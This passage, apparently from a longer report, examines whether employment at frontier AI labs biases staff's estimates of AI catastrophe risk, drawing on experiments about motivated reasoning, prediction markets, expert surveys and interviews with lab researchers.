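People can easily underestimate a risk that still feels remote. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks a future model is 80% likely to be "scary smart", and who would put the chance of disaster at 50% if it were and 10% if it weren't. That person's estimate today should be 42%. If they say 10% because the model still feels remote, working at the lab that builds it will probably raise their estimate to 50%. Their mistake was the initial 10%, and anyone who knew their views could have predicted the increase.

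Carlsmith admits to a similar mistake. In an earlier report, Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then. This implied a less than 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems did arrive, but Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened when facing them than that estimate warranted.

The rule also limits how much change a person can consistently expect. Someone whose estimate is 2% should never think it more than 40% likely that their estimate will one day be 5%. If they believe that a month inside a lab would probably raise it to 5%, they should raise it now. The exception is a change they have reason to distrust. A person with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, and is right not to adjust beforehand. An outsider who expects to be frightened by seeing a powerful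 model up close has to decide whether that fear would be a response to evidence or more like the fear of flying.

A predictable shift is therefore a reason to look for a mistake, but it isn't enough to tell who made it. Some biases also produce no shift on average. In Bénabou's model, people who know they are prone to denial are too hopeful after bad news and too doubtful after good news, because they can't be sure they haven't suppressed something. Their beliefs are correct on average across good and bad news. Only people who underestimate their own denial become too optimistic on average.

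A gap between employees' and outsiders' risk estimates is weaker evidence of bias if outsiders discover it afterwards than if they could have predicted it. A lab's employees may all put the risk at 25% for a good reason, such as having seen the same alarming test. A shift in the same direction at many labs, over many separate results, would be more suspicious. Even then, careful people's estimates would also fall in many small steps if AI were in fact safe.

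### Capability and danger

Access also tells insiders about different things. If disaster requires very powerful AI, then:

risk estimate = (chance that powerful AI arrives in the period) × (chance of disaster if it does)

An outsider who puts these two probabilities at 50% and 20% estimates the risk at 10%. Suppose an insider sees an unreleased model and raises the first probability to 80%. If they learn nothing else, their risk estimate rises to 16%. If they have also seen the company's alignment methods work better than expected, and halve the second probability, their risk estimate falls to 8%. If the methods are failing and they raise the second probability to 30%, their risk estimate is 24%. In all three cases the insider thinks powerful AI is closer than the outsider does, but in the second case they are less worried than the outsider.

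Even perfectly rational insiders may be slightly more worried than outsiders for a while. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be deadly, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign a mile downstream. There is an 80% chance that they see no sign, and then their estimate rises to 10%. If they do see one, it drops to zero. Lab staff who see capabilities early are like passengers at the front of the boat. If outsiders already expect powerful AI, staff will most likely see evidence that it is coming, which raises their estimate of the risk a little.

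### Directions by route

| Route | Risk estimate | Other beliefs it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | Down, unless the person finds another justification; up if their standing depends on the danger | Trust in their own lab, and what rivals would do |
| Learning from colleagues | Towards what the colleagues' evidence supports | Anything the colleagues know about |
| Wanting approval | Towards the local view, perhaps only in public | Any belief the group cares about |
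| Collective denial | Down after bad news, mainly where leaders deny it too | Faith in the leaders' plans |
| Private information | No predictable average change, if outsiders have allowed for it | Capability and danger, which can move in opposite directions |

The routes can also strengthen one another. Privileged access, for example, gives employees more material to build a case for what they already want to believe. An employee who has seen two hundred internal test results can pick out twenty reassuring or twenty alarming ones far more easily than an outsider who has read only the published summary.

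## Experiments and company data on stakes and beliefs

Frontier labs don't hire at random, so the best evidence that having a stake in a question changes what people believe about it comes from other settings, mostly experiments that assigned stakes at random. Random assignment rules out selection because the groups were alike on average beforehand.

### Debaters and the side they are given

In competitive debating, a draw decides which teams argue for a motion and which argue against it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this draw to test whether people come to believe what they have to argue. At four international tournaments, 473 debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and filled in a survey just before they spoke.

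For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, did the UK more harm than good. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. Across 19 motions, debaters rated factual statements that favoured their own side about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. The side they had drawn made no clear difference to how they divided money between charities before the debate, and a small difference afterwards.

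These gaps are between two opposed sides. Debate judges who answered the same factual questions, with no side to defend, gave answers roughly halfway between the two. Having a side to defend had therefore moved each side's factual beliefs by only three or four points.

The debaters then argued for an hour. Afterwards they could name more of the opposing arguments, but Schwardmann and colleagues found that the gaps barely changed, and most of the gap on facts remained the next day. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on facts but were just as overconfident in their side. The judges predicted the size of the effect fairly well, so people in debating know about this bias and still show it. Part of the cause was that debaters thought up more arguments for their own side and didn't correct for this, as Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning would predict.

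### Knowing your side before reading the evidence

On average, laboratory experiments of this kind have found effects about five times as large. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that journals favour large effects and that laboratory researchers pick cases with plenty of room for bias.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports one of the best-known experiments. As *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes it, two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement, and guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the real award earned a $1 bonus. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and both lost money for every five minutes they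 failed to agree.

Half of the participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the testimony. The other half learned their role after they had read it and written down their estimates. The judge had awarded $30,560. Learning the role first widened the gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's guesses of that award by about $25,500, and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by about $26,000.

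Autor's notes suggest that people more easily read evidence in a biased way than change an unbiased estimate they have already made. If so, someone who studied AI risk for years before joining a lab may keep most of their old estimate but still interpret new results from inside the lab with an employee's bias.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. People who knew their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect on settlements. The bias in beliefs replicated better. By Schwardmann and colleagues' figures, the effect on judgments of fairness fell from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.65, and the effect on guesses about the judge from 0.93 to 0.39.

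*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same lawsuit to test a remedy. The participants were 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their grades, and half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. 35% of pairs failed to settle without the list, compared with 4% with it.

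In earlier work by the same team, telling participants about the bias had no effect on it. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. So when lab employees acknowledge that their shares could affect their judgment, as Carlsmith did, the acknowledgment is honest but probably doesn't correct the bias. Writing out the best case against their employer might help more. Babcock and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which considering the opposite view reduced other biases, such as overconfidence.

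### Auditors and hired advisers

Auditors are supposed to be neutral, unlike people in lawsuits and debates, who expect to argue a side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the rules left room for judgment. Half read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The auditors hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. They also valued the company's position more favourably, but that difference could have been due to chance.

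The effect is modest, but it came from a weak influence, since the auditors never met a client and earned nothing by pleasing one. They also had reasons to be careful. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

Moore and colleagues then tried to find out whether money or the relationship was responsible. They recruited 112 members of the public, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The buyer and seller heard their advisers' public opinions of an invented company's value, then negotiated over the company. Each adviser also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

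The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped their client would reward them afterwards. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, but the experiment had only 56 advisers, split between two roles and three pay schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It does show that people can become biased without being paid for it.

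In a further experiment, all advisers received the same pay, but some never met their client, some sat next to them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. The advisers were again biased towards their clients, and closeness made no significant difference. In both experiments, the advisers knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated by how much. In the first experiment, the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

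### Going along with a group

None of these studies tests pressure from colleagues. Solomon Asch tested group pressure in the 1950s by asking people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had confidently given the wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers in 37% of the trials where the group was wrong, and that 44 close replications averaged 25%. In their own version at the University of Bern, 210 people each sat among five actors, and the error rate was 33%.

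Questions about lines have right answers that anyone can see, so they are a poor stand-in for questions about AI risk. Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power in Switzerland, and found a conformity rate of 38%. They also describe a much older experiment by Richard Crutchfield on the claim that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of people who answered alone, 19% agreed with the claim, compared with 58% of those under pressure from a group that agreed with it.

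Asch's subjects answered aloud, so their errors show what people will say, and many may have known which line was right. Crutchfield's subjects answered anonymously, which makes embarrassment a less likely explanation, although they may have taken the group's answers as evidence. In another small study that Franzen and Mader review, 38% of people changed their minds about a local political issue after discussing it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% after reading information that contradicted their view. If AI staff are similar, conversations with colleagues may change more minds than critical articles do.

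But lab employees rarely face a unanimous group. Anthropic staff could see Coxon resign over the danger and Hubinger publicly agree but stay. Even in Asch's experiments, people gave the right answer most of the time.

### Bets inside Google

From the mid-2000s, Google ran internal prediction markets in which ordinary employees bet on questions such as whether a product would launch on time or how many people would be using Gmail by the end of the quarter. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied these markets, along with others at Ford and a third company, and found that the prices at Google were too optimistic.

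Employees were more likely to bet optimistically on a project if they or a friend worked on it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not tell whether these employees believed in their projects or wanted management to think well of them. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. The optimism had disappeared by the end of the period studied, because experienced traders bet against it and less skilled traders dropped out. So a company with biased employees can still produce good forecasts if someone gains by correcting the bias.

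Traders in Google's markets also made unwelcome forecasts. For six quarters in a row, Google failed to hire an executive for a new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail to fill the post. One senior executive joked to the whole company about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing".

The earlier paper *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new Google employees bet somewhat optimistically, and that the optimistic bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Of the evidence in this section, this comes closest to testing whether owning shares in one's employer affects one's judgment. A rising share price makes employees richer, but it may also put them in a good mood or reflect good news about the company, and we can't separate these effects using the bets.

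Cowgill and colleagues also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other made similar bets. According to a 2009 summary of the work, so did people with social or work ties. They may have wanted to agree with one another, or they may have shared what they knew. Teams also sit together, so neighbours would often have had the same information even if they never spoke.

New recruits may have been optimistic because people tend to join companies they have high hopes for. If so, the job seems to have made them more realistic, which is the opposite of the usual worry about lab staff. But optimists may also have left the company or stopped betting.

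### Bankers' own houses

How people use their own money can reveal beliefs that their public statements don't. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) asked whether people who packaged American mortgages into securities saw the crash of 2007–08 coming. They compared the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level managers in that business with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers whose work didn't involve housing.

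The managers seem to have believed in the market whose products they sold. On average, they did not sell houses or even put off buying second ones, as a manager who privately expected a crash would have done. Some groups of managers bought more aggressively during the boom than the analysts and lawyers did, and the managers' housing investments did worse.

This counts against the theory that people inside a dangerous industry know the truth and hide it. It also suggests that privileged access doesn't guarantee foresight, because these managers worked with mortgages every day and foresaw no more than the lawyers. But the managers were not randomly assigned to their jobs. People who were already enthusiastic about housing may have chosen the mortgage business, and large bonuses may have led them to buy bigger homes regardless of where they expected prices to go.

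A similar test would be hard to run on lab employees, because an employee who stops saving for retirement may expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

The debaters, mock litigants and hired advisers could all earn more by being accurate, but they were still biased. A few experiments, including some older ones that Franzen and Mader review, also varied the payment.

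| Task | Change in payment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters judging facts (Schwardmann and colleagues) | Prize of €50 instead of €5 | Gap between the sides 8.1 points instead of 7.5 |
| Debaters judging their side's chances (same study) | The same | Gap of 5.0 points instead of 9.0, possibly by chance |
| Comparing lines in a group (Franzen and Mader) | Payment for right answers instead of none | Errors 25% instead of 33% |
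| Easy eyewitness questions in a group | $20 for the top scorers instead of nothing | Errors about halved, to 15% |
| Hard eyewitness questions in a group | The same | More conformity |
| Trivia with the most popular answer on display | Up to $3 for a right answer | More agreement with the majority |

Payment helped most when people could see the right answer and only had to say it. When the question was hard, payment sometimes made them rely more on the group's answer, which is sensible if the group might know something. The eyewitness study had only 90 participants, so the contrast between its easy and hard questions is uncertain. But the pattern would explain why a larger prize didn't make the debaters' factual beliefs more accurate, since they already wanted to be right and didn't know they were wrong.

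Offering lab staff money for accurate estimates of the chance of extinction might not help, because the chance is hard to estimate. It also isn't really possible, since nobody could collect on a correct prediction that everyone would die. Bets could only cover nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a given test by June.

Real losses didn't correct the mortgage managers' beliefs either, although they had far more than €50 at stake. Google's traders did improve, but they bet repeatedly on questions that were settled within months, so they could learn from their mistakes and the worst traders could leave.

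### What carries over to AI staff

The finding most likely to apply at a lab is that a role can bias people's private judgment even when no money is at stake. It applies most clearly to employees whose job is to argue a case, such as defending a release to regulators. It should also apply to employees whose job is to look for dangers and to campaigners who give speeches about extinction, though it would bias them towards higher risk estimates. The experiments are less relevant to an engineer who makes training runs faster, because that job doesn't assign a side in the argument about extinction.

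The draw moved each side of a debate by about 3.5 points, on questions where the average answer was near 50%. As a rough guide, an effect of the same strength, measured in odds, would move a 10% risk estimate to about 9% or 11%. An effect five times as strong, closer to the average in laboratory studies, would move it to about 5% or 18%, which would matter a good deal to a policymaker who relied on the estimate.

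The effect at a lab could be larger or smaller than in these settings. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment stood to gain a few dollars, while some lab employees own shares that could make them rich. A pay scheme that had no effect with a few dollars at stake might have a large effect with a fortune at stake, and no experiment has tested how payoffs that large affect beliefs.

Debaters and mock litigants also held their roles for an hour or so, while lab staff hold theirs for years. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) argues that professionals lower their standards in small steps, each of which makes it harder to admit that the previous one was wrong. Its example is Arthur Andersen, whose founder once said he wouldn't approve a client's inflated profits for all the money in Chicago. Decades later, the firm was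 telling recruits that it was its clients' business partner. This is an anecdote about one firm, and the Google data point the other way, since employees there grew less optimistic with time.

Feedback may explain the difference. Google's staff found out every quarter whether they had been right. Babcock and colleagues think that even trial lawyers would need many disappointing verdicts before they blamed their own judgment instead of the judge's. Lab employees get quick feedback on some of their beliefs, such as how soon a model will manage a certain task, and should get better at those forecasts with experience. But they get almost no feedback on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so an employee who has been too calm about it for ten years will have had the same experience so far as one who was right to be calm.

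## Surveys that compare lab staff with other groups

In the experiments, giving people a side to defend usually shifted their beliefs towards it. A survey could show whether lab staff and outsiders differ in a similar way, but none of the main surveys of AI experts reports a separate risk estimate for frontier lab staff. The closest comparisons, between industry and university researchers, show little difference in how worried the two groups are.

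### Industry and universities

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. One version of the extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

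AI Impacts reports that the medians for industry and for academia were both at least 5%. So researchers in industry don't generally dismiss the risk, but the comparison is coarse. One median could be higher than the other, and even if both were exactly 5%, one group could have many more members who answered 30% or 50%. Such high answers explain why the mean for the whole sample was three times the median.

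O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3.4% of the answers (about 126) mentioned existential risk, and the share was about the same in industry as in academia. Fewer than a quarter of respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, so probably no more than about 30 of the 126 worked in industry. With numbers that small, the true share in industry could easily be a percentage point higher or lower.

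An open question also measures what comes to mind first rather than how likely people think each risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The total for existential risk also depends on how the answers are sorted. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified fears about safety and 1.0% disempowerment. If none of these answers overlapped, they and the existential ones would come to 12%, slightly more than the 10.6% for malicious use, the most common single worry. Karanam groups several kinds of misuse and overuse in a similar way and gets nearly 25%.

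AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, points out that only 4% of the people the London team contacted responded and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

Where people work seems to matter more when the question is about companies' conduct. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of people working in the AI industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI were even more likely than the public to want companies to get explicit permission first. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that AI experts at American universities were less confident than those at private companies that businesses would develop and use AI responsibly. Company employees may therefore trust companies more without thinking AI is any safer.

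### Safety researchers stand apart

The largest differences appear when a survey counts safety researchers separately. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety and got 111 replies (10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

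| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but slightly less likely to think AGI too distant to worry about or safety work a waste of time. The two groups' averages were within half a point of each other on all nine statements. The survey probably included only 14 industry respondents and 7 safety researchers, since every industry average is a multiple of 1/14 and every safety average is a multiple of 1/7. A gap of 0.3 between 14 people and a few dozen academics could easily be chance.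 The gap of nearly two points between safety researchers and everyone else on the first statement is much harder to attribute to chance.

The least worried respondents also knew the least about ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Field concludes that better explanations of these ideas could help, but the survey can't show that learning about them makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where they would have learned the vocabulary and met others who shared the concern. A lab whose leaders talk about these dangers might influence its engineers in the same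 way, or it might attract engineers who had already read about them.

Estimates of AI risk can also differ widely between employers outside the labs. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers 44 people, and those at MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about extinction, gave much higher estimates than the rest. Staff at most labs would seem less worried than MIRI staff, whatever effect working at a lab has.

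### Panels that recruited lab staff

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) sent survey invitations to 454 people at companies behind leading models and 1,755 people at well-funded AI startups. Thirty people, about 1.4% of those invited, finished the survey, and 27 of them met the researchers' criteria. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which may not be enough to attract busy engineers who own valuable shares.

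The questions were about AI progress and the economy. In the main results, Karger and colleagues combine the 27 industry staff with 25 policy researchers and call the combined group "AI experts". These experts and the economists gave the same median forecast for American economic growth in the late 2020s, 2.5% a year. For the late 2040s, the experts expected 3.0% and the economists 2.5%. When asked to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, the experts expected 5.3% and the economists 3.5%.

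The AI experts therefore expected more growth than the economists did from the same technology. The AI experts may know more about what the systems can do, or may be enthusiastic about the industry, or the economists may know more about how slowly new technologies spread. The policy researchers may also account for some of the difference. Forecasts varied more within each group than between groups, and Karger and colleagues warn that results for the smaller groups describe only the people recruited for the study.

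*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, known as LEAP, that surveys 339 experts every month. The panel has 76 members from industry, but only 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia makes chips rather than frontier models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compares computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on 68 forecasts of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so the institute saw no real sign that industry staff expected faster progress than economists did.

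This is the best survey evidence against a large gap in expectations about progress, but it could miss such a gap at the labs. If the 20 people at the leading companies rated an event 10 percentage points more likely than everyone else did, the average for all 76 industry members would rise by less than three points.

One LEAP question was also a poor test of whether lab staff differ from other experts. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each had happened. The institute first reported the answers as the experts' own probabilities, then revised its report after readers objected. A lab employee who was sure of rapid progress but expected the other panellists to disagree would have given a low number for the rapid scenario, so their answer would have looked like everyone else's.

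The heads of the labs did differ from the panel. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, much sooner than the typical panellist expected. Public predictions by chief executives are therefore a poor guide to what industry staff expect. Field and colleagues' interviews found a gap in views on automating AI research, but they covered a narrower question and a small, selected group of people.

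The panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results for experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the public, but does not divide the experts by employer. The institute knows where its panellists work, so it could publish at least a rough comparison of lab staff with other experts.

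### How much the wording changes the answer

Surveys that use different questions can't be combined to fill this gap. At a Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organisers adapted the AI Impacts question and got a median answer ten times as high. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged 24 separate risks against a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

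| Who answered | What they judged | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Audience at Harvard | Nearly the same question | None | Median between 40% and 60% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, if progress is slow | 2100 | Median 2% |
| The same experts | The same, if progress is rapid | 2100 | Median 10% |
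| The same experts | AI causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
| The 272 experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, which probably explains much of its high figure. The organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank, and asked it more than two years later. The LEAP rows are easier to interpret because the same panel answered all the questions. Its median answer ranged from 2% to 62%, depending on the event, the deadline and the assumed speed of progress. If a lab published its staff's answer to one of these questions, the staff could appear far calmer or far more alarmed than outsiders who had answered a different one.

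Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen researchers different versions of their questions. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction. If lab staff and outsiders answered different versions, a difference of that size could be mistaken for an effect of their jobs.

Policy questions measure risk estimates even less directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Comparing lab staff with academics on that question would be useful, but people may favour a slowdown because they worry about jobs or misinformation, and those who fear extinction may still think a slowdown would fail.

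### Who answers

People who care about AI risk may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts thinks this is probably true of safety researchers, a handful of whom wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. To limit the problem, it described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the overall median can't be due to people with a particular interest in AI risk.

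Sceptics may also choose not to take part in surveys about AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey's questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer because of how they were framed. A tiny, informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that reasons like this might account for a tenth of the people who didn't respond. Other differences in who responds push the results the opposite way. For example, people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded less often than average, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk.

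These distortions are modest in a survey of thousands of researchers, of whom only about 10% said they had a particular interest in the subject. They could be much worse in a survey of lab staff, where a few dozen replies might come mainly from the safety team. In a sample of 27, replacing one person who answers 5% with one who answers 90% raises the average by about three points, which is as large as the effect many of these surveys would be designed to detect.

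A small sample makes a gap hard to detect even if willingness to answer has nothing to do with opinion. If individual risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible when the median is 5% and the mean 16%, a comparison between 27 lab employees and 69 outsiders would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. Those are the numbers of industry staff and economists in Karger and colleagues' final sample. With the same standard deviation, a survey would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gap in the averages. At Karger and colleagues' response rate, recruiting that many lab staff would take about 30,000 invitations, more than the combined LinkedIn headcounts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026. A ten-minute questionnaire should get a higher response rate than an eight-hour one, but it would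 probably need the labs' cooperation.

### What a single date can show

Suppose a lab did cooperate, and its new recruits gave an average risk estimate of 14% while people who had worked there for four years averaged 8%. This gap could appear even if the job hadn't made anyone calmer, because the longer-serving staff are the ones who stayed. If their whole cohort averaged 14% on joining, and the 40% who have since left averaged 23%, those who remained would average 8% without having changed their minds. The lab may also have hired a different kind of person four years ago, before warnings about extinction became common.

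Asking staff what they thought before they joined would help only if they remembered accurately, and motivated reasoning may bias memory too.

Comparing surveys from different years adds another problem, because outsiders' views change too. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. If lab staff answered in spring 2026 and academics had answered the summer before, some of the difference between their answers would be due to news from the months in between. Surveying the same people repeatedly, starting before they are hired, would deal with most of these problems.

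A single survey could still narrow down the explanations if it recorded each person's job and employer, because some models of hiring imply that the largest differences should be between safety staff and developers, while others imply that they should be between labs. None of the surveys here has enough lab staff for that comparison.

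## Interviews and accounts of life inside the labs

Surveys have included too few lab employees to show how a lab's culture affects them. Interviews have included even fewer, but they let people describe what their colleagues talk about, which work gets resources and who leaves.

### Twenty-five researchers on automating their own work

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about AI systems that do AI research, and 25 agreed. They spoke anonymously, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

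Twenty of the 25 participants considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would make the other risks worse. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Participants disagreed more about what this would require. Most of the lab researchers thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected that a conceptual breakthrough would be needed first. The participants who showed little concern were also mostly academics. The lab researchers therefore seem to have been more worried about this risk, which doesn't fit the suspicion that working at a lab makes people complacent.

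There were exceptions on both sides. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student. One lab researcher, who had praised the lab's leaders for raising the dangers themselves, expected gradual change and thought people took too much of an "all or nothing view". Evidently, not all staff whose leaders encourage them to think about an intelligence explosion come to expect one.

The four former lab researchers had mixed views about the path. If people's views shifted back towards those of academics after they left a lab, that would suggest the job had influenced them. But these researchers may have left because they already disagreed, and four people are too few to tell.

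### How the participants explained the split

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), by the study's first author, groups the participants' explanations into selection, closeness to progress, and hype. The "deep believers" who leave academia for a lab can influence the technology there and earn far more.

A former lab researcher thought closeness to the models mattered most. People inside the labs remember what the models were like two and four years earlier, and the objections from those years, which "just turned out to be false". This is a fair reason to expect more progress. But most of the past progress was public within months, so an academic who followed the releases could have learned nearly as much from it. Lab staff may also remember the sceptics' failed predictions better than the optimists', while academics remember decades of promises that AI researchers didn't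 keep.

The sceptical participants said that labs gain by exaggerating because they answer to investors. That could explain what companies announce, but it explains less well what their researchers say in anonymous interviews, where there is no investor to impress. It would apply to the researchers only if they had come to believe the announcements, as the debaters came to believe the side they were assigned.

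### Limits of the interview study

Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through workshops at machine learning conferences. They found the other ten through personal contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and through participants' suggestions of people who had thought hard about the subject or might disagree with them. The academics had therefore probably thought more about automated research than most professors have. One of them, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. A random sample of academics might have shown a wider gap, or many people with no opinion.

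The groups are also very small. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If academics and lab researchers in general held the same views, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

One person read the transcripts and identified the themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the remarks differently. Anthropic's model Claude classified each participant's position for the charts that compare the groups. The example prompt in the paper includes the type of organisation the participant works for. If the other prompts did too, Claude could have classified an ambiguous remark as confident because it came from a lab researcher.

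### What researchers tell a journalist off the record

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, held a series of hour-long, off-the-record conversations with frontier lab researchers, some friends and some strangers. Sun told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a 10% chance of AI killing everybody is "not an uncommon belief" among them. They were also gloomy about jobs. When Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea. *notes on AI, labor, and China*, Sun's 2026 companion piece to a New York Times essay, reports that most people Sun knows in the AI industry think the median person is "screwed".

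Sun asked researchers why they build AI despite the risk. The most common answer was that the benefits, such as an end to disease, are worth it. Many also thought that someone would build it regardless, and that they might make it safer by taking part. Some also wanted a financial stake in the future. Two of these answers closely match the beliefs "Someone else would build it anyway" and "We are the careful ones", which would comfort a worried engineer without lowering their risk estimate. Sun's conversations suggest that researchers rely on such beliefs, though they may have held them before joining a lab.

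Sun also met a few influential people in AI who don't much mind whether humans stay in control, or would prefer that AI systems took over. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs, but it could distort a survey. Someone who would welcome AI successors might not count the end of human control as a disaster, and so might give a lower risk estimate than a colleague who expects the same events.

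In these conversations, Sun reached people who might never fill in a survey and had little reason to repeat their company's official position. But Sun chose whom to talk to and gives no counts, so "not uncommon" could mean one researcher in ten or one in two.

### An insider's account of OpenAI

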